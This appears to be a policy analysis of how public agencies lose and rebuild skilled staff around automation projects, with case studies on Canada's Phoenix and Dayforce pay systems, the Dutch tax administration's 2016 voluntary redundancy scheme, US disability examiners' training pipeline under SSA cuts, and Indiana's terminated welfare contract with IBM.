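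The 2026 audit was fairly positive about the project's management. Unlike in 2016, staff are comparing paycheques from the old and new systems before the launch, and the old system will keep running until every department has moved. But the government has been slow to simplify its pay rules, which reviewers of Phoenix said it should have done first, so Dayforce is building extra programs to handle the existing rules. The department plans nine of these, compared with hundreds of customisations in Phoenix.

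The auditors' main concern about the backlog was that its errors could carry over to Dayforce. If an employee's promotion hasn't been processed when their record moves, Dayforce could start by paying the wrong salary. Someone would then have to correct past pay from Phoenix and current pay in Dayforce. The shorter schedule leaves less time to prevent this.

The department has concentrated on clearing the backlogs of the first organisations to move. Between April and September 2025, it cut its own backlog by 44 percent and that of Shared Services Canada, the government's computing agency, by 61 percent. The backlog for all other organisations fell by 21 percent. Auditors warned that the departments due to move later could end up with more and older cases.

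Since 2024 advisors have also had an AI virtual assistant, meant to help them find and correct discrepancies in the data, and the department wants AI to process more cases on its own. This could help a great deal if AI processes new transactions on time, because they would then never become slow, complicated cases. The very old cases will probably be harder to automate, since many involve several changes that staff entered late or in the wrong order.

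The pay centre still needs its staff. Job cuts elsewhere in the public service have created more pay work, because every departure requires a final calculation. The department extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary staff, mostly advisors, until the end of December 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts*. No department is due to start using Dayforce, the new pay system, before 2027. If the government lets these workers go before Dayforce can do their work, it will repeat the sequence that caused so much trouble in 2016.

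## The Dutch tax administration's redundancy scheme

Like Canada's government, the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, cut staff before its new systems worked. But it let employees decide whether to leave. In 2016 it offered nearly all of its roughly 28,000 staff the chance to resign, in most cases with a payment. Many who accepted had jobs that the administration had not expected to automate.

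### The investment agenda

The programme behind the cuts, the Investeringsagenda (investment agenda), began in May 2015 and was meant to take five to seven years. Taxpayers would deal with the agency through a website instead of getting its letters in blue envelopes. Data analysis would show which taxpayers needed checking, so inspectors could leave the rest alone. The agency expected about 5,000 jobs, most of them administrative, to become unnecessary and planned to create 1,500 new ones in fields such as data analysis.

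The finance ministry later asked two experienced officials to investigate how the staff cuts had gone wrong. In *Onderzoek naar de besluitvormingsprocedures binnen de Belastingdienst*, Borstlap and Joustra (2017) found broad support for the programme's aims, including in the tax offices they visited.

The government had already put the savings in its budget. It expected the departures to save €292m a year in the long run and the new recruits to cost €121m a year, leaving a net saving of €136m a year after other expenses. But the spending came first, so on these figures the programme would still have cost €309m more than it had saved by the end of 2024, and would not have broken even until 2027.

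Managers worried that too few people would leave. The average employee was about 53, only about 3 percent of staff left each year, and about 1 percent left for other jobs. In 2010 the agency had written to 6,000 employees telling them their future lay elsewhere, and had to withdraw the letters after an angry reaction.

### An offer to almost everyone

Under the original, selective plan, employees whose work disappeared would move to Switch, an internal organisation that would give them temporary work and retraining. The agency wanted to shed the equivalent of 4,800 full-time employees, evenly over 2016 to 2019, and assumed that only a quarter would go voluntarily. In August 2015 its board discussed a voluntary departure route for job groups B and C, which faced most of the cuts.

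In November the agency's leaders instead proposed a voluntary scheme for everyone in the tax and benefits offices. One union called this a surprising and generous gift. The agency then let customs officers and fraud investigators apply during the first six months, although the investment agenda did not cover their work. It also promised seven years without forced redundancies, which made it much more dependent on volunteers.

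An employee could leave immediately with a payment of up to €75,000, or a year's salary if that was more. They could also keep working for up to about four years and collect the payment when they left. Under the government's usual rules, the payment shrinks the longer someone stays, but the tax administration's scheme generally reduced it only for people within 18 months of the state pension age. Hardly anyone chose the two other options, which came without a payment.

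More than 2,000 people applied for an interview in the first week of February 2016, and about 7,800 had applied by the time the scheme closed on 1 September. In December the agency expected the equivalent of 5,106 full-time employees to leave with a payment, slightly more than the 4,800 it had wanted.

### Who gains by leaving

A payment like this most benefits employees who lose little by leaving. Suppose an employee earns *w* a year, would get *o* a year from a pension or another job, and would otherwise stay *T* more years. Leaving costs her (*w* − *o*) × *T*. If the payment equals a year's salary, she gains by leaving whenever *T* is less than *w*/(*w* − *o*).

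| Income after leaving, as a share of salary | She gains if she would have stayed for less than |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 year |
| 50% | 2 years |
| 80% | 5 years |
| 95% | 20 years |
| 100% or more | Any length of time |

This calculation leaves out tax, pension rights and how much she likes her job. Still, it shows that people close to retirement and people with good outside offers are likely to volunteer. In schemes where the payment rises with years of service, long-serving staff gain even more. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the employer still needs her job, so an open offer gives the employer little control over which skills it loses.

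Nearly 94 percent of the staff who took the scheme would be 60 or older, and so close to retirement, when they left. People under 55 made up 59 percent of the staff but fewer than 4 percent of the leavers, so the scheme can't have caused many young specialists to leave for private firms. Older staff probably also liked the option to delay leaving. A 60-year-old could work until 64 and then be paid for retiring slightly early.

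The age of the leavers would have mattered less if they had come from the right jobs. These are the agency's figures, in full-time equivalents:

| Job category | Planned departures | Expected departures, December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups B and C | 2,710 | 1,559 |
| Groups E and F | 944 | 1,806 |
| Groups D, I and I+ | 36 | 255 |
| Other posts, grades 3 to 10 | 504 | 589 |
| Other posts, grades 11 to 18 | 604 | 897 |

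The agency came close to its overall target, but 1,459 of the departures, or 29 percent, were beyond what it had planned for their category. The real mismatch was probably larger, because each category covers many different jobs. The total also included 382 departures from customs and the fraud investigation service, where the agency had planned none.

It is less clear whether managers could keep people they needed. In January 2016 the agency told an advisory committee that it checked each applicant's work before agreeing to let them go, and that this removed the risk to its operations. The finance ministry's financial controllers disagreed. Borstlap and Joustra concluded that some people were leaving before their jobs had disappeared and others were leaving jobs that would continue.

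### How the scheme was decided

Officials had foreseen the problem. In September 2015 an internal memo warned that the "wrong" people might volunteer if the agency did not specify which jobs it would cut. The advisory committee warned in November of vacancies in work that still had to be done. Three days later, the minutes of a board meeting noted that good employees the agency wanted to keep might take the offer. The proposal went to the unions a week after that.

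The commission found that few people were in a position to stop the scheme. Three senior officials had designed the investment agenda with Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister responsible for taxes, with little involvement from the rest of the board or the ministry's controllers. The head of the agency left on 31 October 2015. His successor started the next day without a handover file and reached an outline agreement with the unions five weeks later. Nobody had drawn up a written mandate for the negotiations.

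Wiebes received no formal papers asking him to approve the scheme. One of the three officials brought an undated memo about the scheme's costs to a meeting with him on 23 November and took it away afterwards. The commission could not establish whether they had discussed it. The advisory committee was a weak check too, since each of its three outside experts was hired for 3 percent of a full-time job, or about an hour a week.

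By the end of March 2016 the agency agreed with the controllers that it had to renegotiate. The renegotiation took three months, and members of two of the four unions voted against the changes. Officials expected the scheme to cost €1,286m, about twice the budget, if it stayed open until 2023 as planned. Closing it early brought the estimate down to €714m, including €179m for a levy that the Belastingdienst itself charges employers whose redundancy schemes are really early retirement.

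Closing the scheme limited the damage but did not bring anyone back.

### Departures ahead of the new methods

The commission's first recommendation, in January 2017, was to prioritise keeping tax collection running over the coming months, because the timing of the departures did not match the changes in daily work that were supposed to make them possible. By then the investment agenda had stalled. Its programme director had warned ministers in December that, without intervention, they could expect at most gradual and limited improvement.

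The scheme came at an especially bad time for the agency's computer systems. The Dutch Court of Audit had found that the agency kept poor records of how its old systems depended on each other, and that only employees close to retirement knew. Those employees had the most reason to take the payment. The agency would also need their knowledge more than before, because it would have to run the old systems alongside the new ones for several years.

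The Belastingdienst did have some warning. Only about a third of the leavers were due to go in 2016, and the rest would leave in stages until 2020, on dates set in their agreements. Most of them stayed in their usual jobs in the meantime. The Belastingdienst could in principle use these years to hire successors and have the leavers train them, whereas Canada's pay centre had to replace most of its experienced advisors almost at once.

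Tax revenue also held up. Staff continued to collect an average of €1bn every working day, and revenue in 2016 was €4.3bn above the forecast made that September. This is only limited reassurance, because most tax is paid without an inspector's involvement. Taxpayers also rarely complain about not being audited, so missed audits draw less attention than late benefit payments.

### Repairs in 2017

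The government accepted all of the commission's conclusions. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris en de minister van Financiën* (2017), published on the same day as the inquiry, made room to recruit 140 full-time equivalents for critical posts, in addition to the 350 already planned. The total of 490 equalled about a third of the 1,459 excess departures.

The agency was recruiting by July, according to the progress report *Voortgang implementatie aanbevelingen Commissie onderzoek Belastingdienst* (2017). It was also reworking the investment agenda, this time with ideas from the staff who did the work. In December the final report, *Afrondende voortgangsrapportage implementatie aanbevelingen Commissie onderzoek Belastingdienst* (2017), concluded that the agency could keep operating for the time being. But candidates with specialist knowledge were still scarce, and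 recruitment would have to continue in 2018.

These reports are a poor guide to whether the agency recovered its skills. Their recruitment sections omit hiring totals, how long new inspectors took to train, and whether any leavers came back. "Continuity" is also a much lower standard than successfully reversing the cuts, since an agency can keep collecting taxes while auditing fewer companies or auditing them less well.

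The government still intended to eliminate as much work by 2024 as it had planned in 2015, and it wasn't trying to restore the old workforce. In late 2017 the finance minister released part of the money requested for 2018, partly because officials thought withholding it would probably put the agency's operations at greater risk. The agency had a stronger reason to continue with the technology because it had lost the staff.

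### Would the knowledge have gone anyway?

In March 2016 the agency's leaders argued for the scheme by describing an organisation that was stuck, where hardly anyone left and little changed. They said that if they waited for new working methods before reducing staff, people would never start moving. They also thought departures would themselves encourage people to find new ways of working.

The agency was going to lose much of the knowledge anyway. In 2015 the consultancy Oliver Wyman expected 60 percent of the staff to retire within 10 to 15 years. The scheme brought many of these retirements forward, but not by long. If the leavers aged 60 or over would otherwise have worked until 66, the agency lost about two years of work from each of them on average, or about three if they would have worked until 67.

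An experienced inspector could have used those years to teach a successor, but the agency had few successors to teach. Borstlap and Joustra found that it had done no meaningful recruitment of new tax officials for ten years. If that had continued, slower departures would only have delayed the loss of knowledge a little. The scheme did the most harm in jobs where the agency could have hired a replacement in time but didn't.

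The agency needed renewal, but that was mainly a reason to hire. To get younger inspectors, it could have recruited them first and offered the payments afterwards, job by job. This would have meant paying two people for one job for a while, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to remove 5,000 jobs and add 1,500. The commission warned that without regular recruitment the agency would soon need another redundancy scheme.

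Staff shortages at the tax administration are a political issue again. In parliamentary questions, Stultiens asked whether it had too few people to deal with €16.5bn of tax debts on which it had already taken action (*Gemiste inkomsten door personeelstekorten bij de Belastingdienst*, 2026). Eerenberg, the junior minister, replied that 99 percent of the agency's claims are paid on time (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stultiens over gemiste inkomsten door personeelstekorten*, 2026). In an opinion piece, Kerstholt cites a former official's warning that the agency's capacity for audits is shrinking (*De Belastingdienst laat miljarden liggen, maar het kabinet bezuinigt*).

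These questions and warnings don't measure how many inspector posts are empty or how many companies go unaudited. The scheme also probably explains little of any current shortage. Someone who left at 63 in 2016 would now be 73, and even most of those who left in 2020 would have reached retirement age. Retirement, a decade of weak recruitment before 2016 and the scarcity of specialists are more likely causes. The scheme's lasting effect is probably on the people hired since, some of whom had fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

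New cuts could add to the shortage. In *Een bezuiniging op de belastingdienst van 440 miljoen euro met grote gevolgen*, the member of parliament Van Brenk (2026) asked ministers about the revenue the state might lose from a €440m cut to the tax administration. In *De toekomstbestendigheid van de Belastingdienst*, another member, Van Dijk (2026), asked which lessons from earlier reorganisations the agency was demonstrably applying.

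## Training disability examiners in the United States

The Dutch tax administration lost people who could have trained their successors. The harm from such a loss depends on how long training takes, and American disability examiners are a well-measured example. They decide whether applicants for federal disability benefits are too ill or injured to work. The state offices that employ them couldn't replace departing examiners fast enough. Automation did not cause this shortage, which managers blame on poor pay and increasingly difficult work, but it still shows how long adjudicators take to train.

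### What an examiner has to learn

A claimant applies to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which checks the non-medical requirements, such as limits on income. It then sends the claim to the state's Disability Determination Services office. The federal government pays for these offices, but the examiners are state employees on state pay scales.

An examiner collects the medical evidence and judges what is wrong with the claimant, when it began, how severe it is and whether it is likely to improve. The examiner may then have to work out what jobs the person could still do, which can involve a five-step analysis of skills from earlier work. One claimant's records can run to thousands of pages. Managers interviewed for the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025) said electronic records had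 increased the reading.

New examiners typically spend a year in training, although each state sets its own requirements. Experienced examiners often have to stop or reduce their casework to teach them. A recruit takes about two years to noticeably raise the office's output. The Social Security Advisory Board (2025), an independent body that advises the government, says examiners need more than two years to become proficient.

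SSA's own claims representatives, who process applications for benefits, also typically need two years before they can handle a large and varied workload, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (Romig and O'Connor, 2026). Canada's pay centre, by comparison, gave most of its recruits about 12 weeks of training.

Many examiners leave before they become fully productive. From 2019 to 2023, an average of 19 percent left each year, compared with 13 percent of all staff in the state offices. At that rate, a third of a class of recruits would be gone after two years. The published rates combine trainees with veterans, so a class may shrink faster or more slowly than this. Turnover was already high in 2004, when GAO found that examiners left about twice as often as federal employees doing similar work.

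States lose examiners at very different rates. Vermont lost 4.6 percent a year and Montana lost 62.8 percent. Vermont had reviewed the job's classification for the first time in 15 years and introduced a career ladder with pay rises. Alaska began a similar review in 2022 but had not finished it by November 2024. Alaska's examiners earned up to 25 percent less than those elsewhere, despite the state's high cost of living.

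### Why hiring comes in bursts

A state office usually needs SSA's permission to replace an examiner who leaves. SSA often gives permission late in the fiscal year, which runs from October to September, because Congress has been slow to pass a budget. The office then has to complete the state's own hiring process before the federal permission expires. In New Jersey this process takes about nine months, so a new examiner there may not be fully useful until nearly three years after the office starts hiring.

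SSA officials told the inspector general that they avoid hiring throughout the year because the next budget might not cover the new salaries. SSA hiring freezes can also stop a state office from filling posts even when it still has federal money to pay for them.

This caution is understandable, but it makes training harder. A freeze reduces the number of experienced examiners, and when it ends, the office hires a large class at once. The office would do better to hire a few people every year, even at the risk of sometimes having slightly too many.

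### The same headcount and fewer decisions

Two SSA actuaries measured what happens when trainees replace experienced staff. Goss and Stephens (2024), in *Social Security Disability Claims Pending Determination*, compared the state offices in 2018 and 2023:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All examiners | 7,021 | 7,039 |
| Examiners in their first year | 296 | 1,340 |
| Trained examiners | 6,725 | 5,699 |
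| Trained examiners not teaching | 6,627 | 5,252 |
| Decisions made | 3.79m | 3.04m |

The number of examiners hardly changed, but decisions fell by 20 percent. The number of trained examiners free to decide claims fell by 21 percent. About three quarters of that drop came from having fewer trained examiners, and a quarter came from trained examiners spending more time teaching, although the Advisory Board attributes the drop to examiners being pulled away to teach.

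Goss and Stephens estimated the number of teachers by assuming that every three trainees needed one full-time teacher, and they credited all decisions to the examiners who weren't teaching. Trainees and teachers surely decided some claims, so the two percentages probably match a little more closely than they should. The pandemic also made medical records harder to get, although that problem had largely passed by 2023.

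Between 2019 and 2023, the number of people waiting for a first decision on a disability claim rose from 573,000 to 1.12 million, and the average wait rose from 121 days to 219. New claims fell by 5 percent over the same period, so the delays came from lost capacity rather than a surge in demand.

The new examiners eventually helped. In 2024 the number of examiners with at least a year's experience rose by 9 percent, and the number of initial decisions rose by 15 percent.

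The state figures are less consistent. Kansas lost almost half its examiners each year but had one of the highest outputs per worker. Vermont kept nearly all of its examiners and had the second-lowest output per worker, yet its claimants waited 125 days on average, compared with 171 in Kansas. Heavy caseloads may both raise the number of decisions per worker and drive examiners to leave. If so, an agency that responds to a shortage by giving its remaining examiners more cases could lose more of them.

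### How many recruits an office needs

Suppose an office needs 100 trained examiners and has 40. Training takes two years, and a quarter of the trainees leave each year. To gain 60 trained examiners, the office has to hire 60/0.75², or about 107 recruits.

If one examiner can supervise three trainees, 36 of the 40 have to teach. If teaching takes half their time, the office's output falls from 40 examiners' worth of work to 22. In the second year about 80 trainees remain, and output rises to between 26 and 27.

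Over the two years, the office does about 32 examiner-years less work than if it had hired nobody. It makes this up within about six months of the recruits finishing training, because it then has 60 more examiners. Hiring is clearly worthwhile, but a manager judged on this year's waiting times would look better by not hiring.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Recruits needed | Examiners who must teach | Lowest output |
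|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 36 | 22 |
| Training takes one year | 80 | 27 | 26.5 |
| Trainees leave at Vermont's rate | 66 | 22 | 29 |
| Teaching takes a quarter of an examiner's time | 107 | 36 | 31 |
| The office kept 60 examiners | 72 | 24 | 48 |
| The office kept 30 examiners | 125 | 42 | Not enough teachers |

The number of examiners the office kept matters most. Each one can decide claims or teach, and reduces the number of recruits the office needs. If it kept fewer than 38, it can't teach all its recruits at once. An office with 30 would have to hire in two classes, which could take up to four years. During the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment agency far exceeded the limit of three trainees per teacher.

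The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that trainees decide no claims. If each of the 107 recruits did a fifth of an examiner's normal work, they would make up for the whole initial fall in output. But the calculation also assumes that none of the 40 veterans leaves. If they left at 16 percent a year, the rate for all examiners in 2024, only 28 would remain after two years. The office would then need 128 recruits and 43 teachers, more than it has.

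### Social Security's cuts in 2025 and 2026

SSA lost about 7,500 of its own employees, or 13 percent, between January 2025 and January 2026. It hired fewer than 100 people in all of 2025. By April 2026 it had 49,356 employees, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administrative issues at the Social Security Administration* (2026). The center is a think tank critical of the cuts, and it also produced Romig and O'Connor's paper.

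The state offices also shrank by about 9 percent, from the equivalent of 13,424 full-time staff in fiscal 2024 to an estimated 12,226 in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Administration (SSA) Staffing Levels* (2026).

As at the IRS, the administration is relying on technology to make up for at least some of the lost staff. Frank Bisignano, commissioner of the Social Security Administration (SSA), calls the approach "digital-first". The SSA's *FY 2027 President's Budget* asks for $1.9bn for information technology, but about two thirds of the agency's non-staff technology budget goes on maintaining existing systems.

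SSA filled the most visible gap by reassigning 1,000 field office workers to its national phone line from July 2025, and it added others later. Many had never served the public directly, and they received only a few hours of training. FedManager's *SSA Staffing Cuts Fuel Union Push for Additional $3 Billion* puts the number taken from claims processing at about 2,000. Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* (2026) reported that hundreds more employees faced permanent, forced reassignments in December 2026, partly to help the phone centre.

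SSA says callers to the national line waited an average of 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes two years earlier. The improvement is probably smaller. Romig and O'Connor point out that the agency records a wait of zero for anyone who chooses a callback, as about three quarters of callers seeking an agent did in early 2026. The reassigned workers also left other work behind.

SSA now has few people in training. At the start of 2026, fewer than 850 of its roughly 50,000 employees were in their first two years of federal service. The agency reportedly aimed to add 1,000 workers during the year, at least 700 of them in customer service, but about 5,000 people leave in a typical year. Even if it starts hiring heavily in 2027, many of the new claims representatives won't be fully productive until 2029.

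### Why the backlog fell anyway

The disability backlog fell while staff numbers were falling, which looks like evidence against the importance of the training pipeline. These are the numbers of people waiting for a first decision:

| Date | Claims waiting |
|---|---|
| End of fiscal 2019 | 573,000 |
| June 2024 | 1,270,000 |
| End of fiscal 2024 | 1,176,000 |
| End of fiscal 2025 | 885,000 |
| Early 2026 | 830,000 |
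| End of fiscal 2026 | 911,000 |

The figures for June 2024 and early 2026 come from the agency's statement in the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). The latest figure comes from *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), which summarizes the agency's own announcement.

The backlog began to fall in mid-2024, before the staff cuts and the digital-first strategy. SSA credits its new technology and processes, which may well have helped. But the large classes hired in 2022 and 2023 were becoming productive at about the time the decline began, and in June 2024 SSA simplified the work by requiring examiners to consider only the last 5 years of a claimant's jobs, down from 15.

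Disability claims also fell, by 7 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to an Urban Institute analysis cited in Fortune (2026). If the decline lasted all year, SSA received about 160,000 fewer claims, which would account for more than half of that year's fall in the backlog. Some people may have given up on applying because SSA had fewer staff to help them, in which case the staffing cuts reduced the backlog partly by making it harder to apply.

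The hiring freeze may also have helped for a while, because when an office stops hiring, the examiners who train new hires can go back to deciding claims. Under Goss and Stephens' assumptions, ending all training in 2023 would have freed about 447 examiners, increasing the number available to decide claims by 9 percent. The harm comes a year or two later, when veterans have left and nobody is ready to replace them.

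The recent figures are consistent with this, although they don't prove it. The backlog grew by about 81,000 between early 2026 and the end of the fiscal year. SSA announced a 23 percent reduction, measured against 2024, but the backlog was larger than a year earlier and well above the 815,000 SSA had estimated in its budget. The average wait had fallen by 40 days since fiscal 2024, to about 198 days, but SSA had expected 180. A recovery in applications could also explain the backlog's growth, and SSA's announcement doesn't include the number of trained examiners who remain.

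Predicting a backlog from staffing alone is risky. In 2024 Goss and Stephens projected that if the number of examiners stayed the same, the backlog would more than triple by 2033, even with better retention. They assumed that applications would rise by 17.8 percent over the decade. They did anticipate that faster first decisions would lead to more appeals. The number of people waiting for an appeal hearing rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000. SSA had lost 13 percent of its administrative law judges, who decide these appeals.

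### Can the training be shortened?

One option is to give each examiner a narrower job. From fiscal 2027, SSA will take over the state offices' medical reviews of people who already receive benefits, leaving state examiners to concentrate on new claims and first appeals. This should free up time in the state offices, but SSA plans to process 600,000 reviews at the federal site that year and will need trained staff there. State examiners will still have to learn to judge medical evidence, which is probably the slowest part of their training.

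An office short of examiners may also be able to borrow staff. In testimony, the Social Security Administration (2025) described new federal disability divisions staffed with reassigned employees. Federal centres handled less than 1 percent of disability claims between 2012 and 2015, and 4.8 percent of those received in 2025 up to late August. But some state directors told the Advisory Board that federal employees sent to help them needed significant training and oversight from state staff, so borrowed employees may take up the time of the people an office is short of.

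Retired examiners should be much more useful, because they could decide claims or teach almost immediately. If the office in the calculation brought back ten for two years, its lowest output would rise from 22 to 32. There is little evidence on how many would return, but Michigan's unemployment agency found far too few during the pandemic.

An AI assistant that summarised medical files would let trained examiners decide more claims, while an AI tutor that answered trainees' questions would let teachers return to their own cases. In the calculation, halving the time spent on teaching raises the lowest output to 31, compared with 26.5 for halving the length of training. A good tutor could therefore be valuable even if recruits still took two years to become proficient.

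So far, there is better evidence for tools that speed up cases than for tools that help examiners learn faster. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) reports that, according to an SSA official, a new system can deliver complete medical records within minutes. This cuts the time examiners spend waiting for evidence, but they still have to understand it. The inspector general recommended that SSA consider using AI to analyze claimants' job skills, and SSA agreed. If the software did that analysis reliably, recruits might have less to learn.

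Recruits would still need to know enough to notice when an AI assistant was wrong. The Department of Veterans Affairs says AI won't replace the people who process its claims. A member of Congress said that some of the department's employees had reported incorrect information from its claims technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). A recruit who has relied on the assistant from the first day may miss such errors, and someone experienced would then have to check the work of both.

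## Indiana's welfare contract with IBM

An agency can avoid years of training if its former staff still do the same work for another employer. Indiana was in this position in 2009, when it fired IBM less than three years into a ten-year contract to automate and help run its welfare system. About 1,400 state employees had moved to IBM and its subcontractors. The state kept most of the subcontractors and soon began planning to move caseworkers from call centres back into local offices.

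### What the state handed over

Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration decides who gets food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Before the contract it had about 2,000 caseworkers, and an official told Government Technology that each worked in their own way.

Indiana's welfare agency received more than a million applications a year and made many mistakes. *Postmortem on a Public Sector Contract Collapse* (Heinrich and Malatesta, 2022) cites error rates of about 35 percent for decisions on long-term nursing home care and 25 percent for cash assistance applications. Almost half of clients said it was difficult to reach a caseworker. The error rates come from the request for information that the state sent to possible vendors in 2005, so officials had a reason to choose figures that made the agency look bad. Even so, restoring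 the old service would not have achieved much.

Indiana signed the $1.3bn contract with IBM on 27 December 2006. IBM hired at least eight subcontractors. The main one, Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), had already helped operate the state's eligibility systems. Under the contract, people would apply online or by phone, and staff would process applications centrally instead of in county offices.

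Claimants also lost their named caseworkers under the new system. According to Government Technology, documents and tasks went into a shared electronic system, and any worker who answered the phone could in theory help. A claimant no longer had to wait for one busy person, but nobody was responsible for following a case to the end. Canada's pay centre had similar trouble when it divided an employee's problems among several advisors.

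Indiana kept control of policy and the final say on eligibility, while the contractors collected evidence and prepared cases. The state therefore had little need for a formal reversal later, but it had given up many of the people who did the work.

In July 2007 Mitch Roob, who ran the agency, said that 99.3 percent of the eligible employees had taken jobs with IBM or its subcontractors, which means about ten refused. Roob was answering union criticism of the privatisation and may have chosen a flattering figure. Even a much lower rate would contrast with the rate in Canada, where very few pay advisors agreed to move to Miramichi.

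### Why the state abandoned the design

IBM and its partners first processed applications the old way. In October 2007 they introduced the new system in 12 counties with about a tenth of the state's caseload. From the start, many calls went unanswered and backlogs continued. The state nevertheless approved the system for 27 more counties in March 2008 and another 20 in May, which brought the total to 59 of 92 counties.

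Federal officials then advised Indiana to stop expanding the pilot because claimants were waiting too long for food stamps, according to Government Technology's *Feds Suggest Indiana FSSA Halt Welfare Automation Pilot*. Roob conceded processing had slowed since it began but said waits were still within the federal limit. In 2009 the federal Medicaid agency also found deficiencies in how Indiana processed applications, according to Midpage, a legal research site.

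Demand was rising at the same time. Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled in the recession, floods and storms hit the state in 2008, and a new health insurance plan attracted far more applicants than the state had forecast. These events must explain some of the backlog, but they can't explain all of it, because the pilot was in trouble before the floods and the worst of the recession.

The Indiana Supreme Court later refused to excuse IBM on these grounds. Justice David (2016), in *State v. International Business Machines Corp*, pointed out that the contract gave IBM ways to deal with such events. IBM had consistently missed some of its timeliness targets and had paid penalties for poor performance. Still, when Governor Mitch Daniels announced the termination, he credited IBM with creating a paperless system, reducing fraud and saving money.

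In March 2009 Anne Murphy, Roob's successor, asked IBM to fix 36 problems. IBM's plan to fix them took effect on 1 July. The next day, Murphy wrote to colleagues about preparing for a possible breach-of-contract case, which suggests that she already doubted the plan would work.

In September the state gave up on the centralised design and chose a "hybrid" that would return eligibility decisions to local offices and let claimants meet staff in person. It asked IBM to build this for no extra pay, apparently because it had no money budgeted, and IBM refused. On 15 October the state gave notice that it would end the contract on 14 December.

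The dispute over price is an example of vendor dependence. An agency that employs its own caseworkers can usually move them to another office, but Indiana had to renegotiate its contract or find a way out of it.

### Moving caseworkers back to local offices

The state planned to start the hybrid in ten southwestern counties in the last week of January 2010, about four months after choosing it. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that many caseworkers, both state and contractor employees, would move from call centres into local offices. The state took over IBM's role as general contractor and kept most of the subcontractors, including ACS.

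Indiana's case is one of the better counterexamples to the idea that staffing cuts are hard to reverse. The state could move so quickly most likely because experienced caseworkers were still nearby and employed. It didn't have to find 1,400 people, persuade former staff to come back, or teach new staff the eligibility rules. Michigan's unemployment agency had to do all of this during the pandemic.

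Indiana could also still fall back on its old method, because the rollout had stopped before it reached 33 counties, including those containing Indianapolis, Gary and South Bend. Caseworkers there still dealt with claimants face to face. If the state had converted every county on schedule, it would have had fewer staff with recent practice in the old method and no working example of it.

The reversal was only partial, though. The agency had no timetable for extending the hybrid to the other 49 automated counties, so at first Indiana would have three systems. Even after the state replaced the company managing the project, many of the caseworkers who returned to local offices still worked for private companies.

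Keeping ACS was convenient because it knew the state's systems and already employed people who could do the work. The decision also left the state dependent on a company that may have wanted IBM to fail. Heinrich and Malatesta interviewed 33 people involved in the project, several of whom called ACS uncooperative. One witness testified that an ACS manager had secretly worked to get IBM fired. Heinrich had given expert testimony in the case, so their paper is not fully independent of it.

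It is harder to say when service recovered. The agency expected to spend about two months fixing early faults before the data would show whether the hybrid was working. Much later figures look better than those from before IBM, when officials found mistakes in 12 percent of food stamp cases. The payment error rate was 9.27 percent in the 2024 federal fiscal year and provisionally between 6 and 7 percent in 2025, according to Indiana Public Media's *FSSA hiring 400 employees to monitor Medicaid eligibility ahead of work requirements* (2026). But the earlier and later rates may not measure the same thing, and too much changed in between to credit the hybrid with any improvement.

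### What it cost to leave

The state and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010, the state for more than $170m and IBM for more than $52m. The main question was whether IBM's breach was "material", meaning serious enough to justify ending the contract.

| Ruling | Result |
|---|---|
| Trial court, 2012 | The breach was not material, and the state owed IBM about $62.7m |
| Court of Appeals, 2014 | The breach was material, but IBM could keep $49.5m of its award |
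| Supreme Court, 2016 | The breach was material, and the trial court had to calculate damages |
| Trial court, after 2016 | IBM owed the state $128m, or $78.2m after subtracting what the state owed IBM |
| Court of Appeals, 2018 | The damages stood, but IBM was due interest on its $49.5m from 2012 |
| Supreme Court, June 2019 | The damages stood, and IBM's interest did not run from 2012 |

In October 2019 the Supreme Court settled one last detail of the litigation, which had lasted almost as long as the original contract would have. The court ruled that IBM's interest ran from 14 March 2018, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2019).

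The $49.5m is a useful measure of the cost of leaving a vendor. It included $40m for taking over IBM's subcontracts and $9.5m for equipment the state kept. The state argued that the $40m was a penalty for ending the contract, but the Court of Appeals disagreed in 2014 because the state had received something valuable in return.

The hybrid also cost more to run than IBM's design because it needed extra office space, extra staff and renegotiated subcontracts. The trial court awarded the state $125m for these costs, the most the contract allowed for direct damages, so the real cost may have been higher. Adding the $49.5m brings the cost of leaving IBM to at least $174.5m, or about 13 percent of the contract's original value.

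IBM bore most of this, but the result could easily have been different. In *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (David, 2019), the majority let the $125m award stand. Justice Slaughter dissented, arguing that IBM had never agreed to provide the hybrid and that the contract limited damages for such indirect costs to $3m. If the other justices had applied that limit to the whole $125m, the state would have owed IBM about $47m instead of receiving $78m. An agency thinking about firing its vendor should probably not budget for winning in court, and it needs the money for new offices and staff years before any damages arrive.

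Slaughter also warned that vendors might now avoid Indiana or charge it more to cover the risk. That seems plausible, although the state has continued to find contractors.

### Four kinds of vendor dependence

An agency can depend on a vendor for software, data, staff, or knowledge of how the work is done. Even if it ends one of these dependencies, the others may keep it from leaving the vendor.

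| What the vendor controls | What the agency needs in order to leave | Contract terms that help |
|---|---|---|
| Software and code | A working copy, the right to change it and someone who understands it | Ownership or a permanent licence, access to the source code, an option to buy equipment |
| Data | Complete records, including unfinished cases, in a format another system can read | Return of data on request, an agreed format, regular test transfers |
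| Knowledge of the process | Written procedures and time to work alongside the vendor | Manuals that the agency owns, handover training, a period of overlap |
| People | Enough experienced staff who are willing to change employer | The right to take over subcontracts, no restrictions on hiring the vendor's staff, transfer of benefits |

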